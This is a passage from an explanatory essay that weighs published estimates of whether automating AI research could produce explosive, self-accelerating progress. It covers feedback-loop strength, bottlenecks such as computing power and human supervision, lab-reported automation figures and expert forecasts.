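Four of the five central values are above the threshold, but only one of the ranges is entirely above it. The main difficulty is measuring efficiency. Tadepalli's sources are compatible with efficiency growth of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and that uncertainty alone would put the returns anywhere between about 0.5 and 2.3. His figure also depends on how research effort is measured. It would fall from 1.07 to 0.84 if effort had tripled every year, as it has on some estimates that include computing power.

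Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if returns stayed as high as Ho and Whitfill estimate and nothing else slowed it down. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Other constraints could easily prevent an explosion. One is computing power, which AI researchers need for experiments as well as for running the AI systems that design them. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, but an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

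### When people still do some of the work

The returns to research effort apply once AI does all the research. Until then, tasks that only people can do may delay the rest. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

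He therefore sets two conditions for a software-driven explosion. First, efficiency has to improve fast enough to keep increasing the supply of AI labour. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Second, capability has to improve fast enough to keep reducing the share of tasks that need a person, because efficiency gains alone would leave a vast number of AI researchers waiting for a few people.

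Tadepalli estimates the second condition by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in its tests. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, so three doublings would leave about 6 per cent of the original amount. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

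This estimate looks optimistic. It assumes that AI research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's tests, and that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But a short task can be hard to automate if it calls for judgement. For example, an experienced researcher may take ten minutes to choose between two promising research directions.

Tadepalli drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent, only efficiency fell short. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to reflect the published evidence. The draws are more useful for showing what to measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

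### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback from recent AI systems. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without growth in the number of people or in the computing power used for training. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points. They assume that returns to research effort are 1, so progress can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double the effective amount of research, which requires each point to add about 15 per cent.

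Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is what a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to over 16 points. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

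A loop of this strength would still speed up progress, although its strength is a little under 0.6 and the threshold is 1. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency would lead to a further gain of almost 0.6 per cent, then about 0.3 per cent, and so on. If people and computing power kept growing at their usual rates, steady progress would be more than twice as fast as without the loop. If those inputs stopped growing, progress would slow down again.

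The loop also seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An average since early 2025 could therefore understate the loop's current strength. In a note about the paper, METR researchers who worked on it call its calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

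The feedback could also rise above the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others. A spurt would continue only if AI learned to improve the part that had become the bottleneck.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a further loop, in which better AI makes the economy more productive and the extra output pays for more research. In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This doesn't contradict the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which concerns AI systems that still leave much of the work to people. But if any essential loop has a minimum length, as seems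 likely for building chip factories, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity. There would still be a period of very fast growth, at a speed that depends on that minimum.

### The case for lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect. He argues that a runaway loop must be closed, produce larger gains each time and not lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

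Several things slow self-improvement. AI is best at improving a single measurable score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Adding more AI agents also helps less and less. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents and something from 30, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest the same solutions. And people in each company will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

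The point about extra workers supports a low λ, which would make a singularity less likely but wouldn't establish that progress will be linear. In the standard equation, linear growth requires an r of 0, so β would have to exceed λ by a full point. Whether progress is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. Steady progress on Epoch's index is linear by definition, yet it corresponds to exponential growth in the efficiency and computing power behind it. Lambert's frictions are a better argument against a sudden takeoff, which is his main target, than against continued exponential progress.

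His point about human supervision would also be weaker if AI systems could supervise each other. He expects them to have the same trouble finding enough useful work for thousands of agents. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how quickly the value of additional AI researchers declines when no person has to direct them.

### What the laboratories report

AI is quickly taking over research work, according to the companies' own figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

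These figures are compatible with a modest acceleration. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI does 80 per cent of it instantly. The researcher then needs 60 per cent as long as before and works about 1.7 times as fast. If AI instantly did 26 per cent of all research work, people would still have to do the other 74 per cent, so the same work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. AI could have a larger effect by doing extra work that nobody had time for, but its share of existing work doesn't measure the value of that extra work.

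Productivity figures are more relevant but vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list three. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. It is easy to produce more lines of code without making more progress, and the other two figures rely on people's impressions of their own work.

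Judgement about what to try next may be more revealing, because it is one of the parts of research that have been hardest to automate. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than human researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that the gains from automation aren't yet large enough for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

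Forecasts also differ according to what people are asked to predict. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor autonomously by the end of 2028. In August 2025, the median expert in a forecasting survey gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, gave it 8 per cent. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because an AI that can build its successor without help might still take as long as people do now. But much of the difference may come from new evidence or from Clark's optimism about AI.
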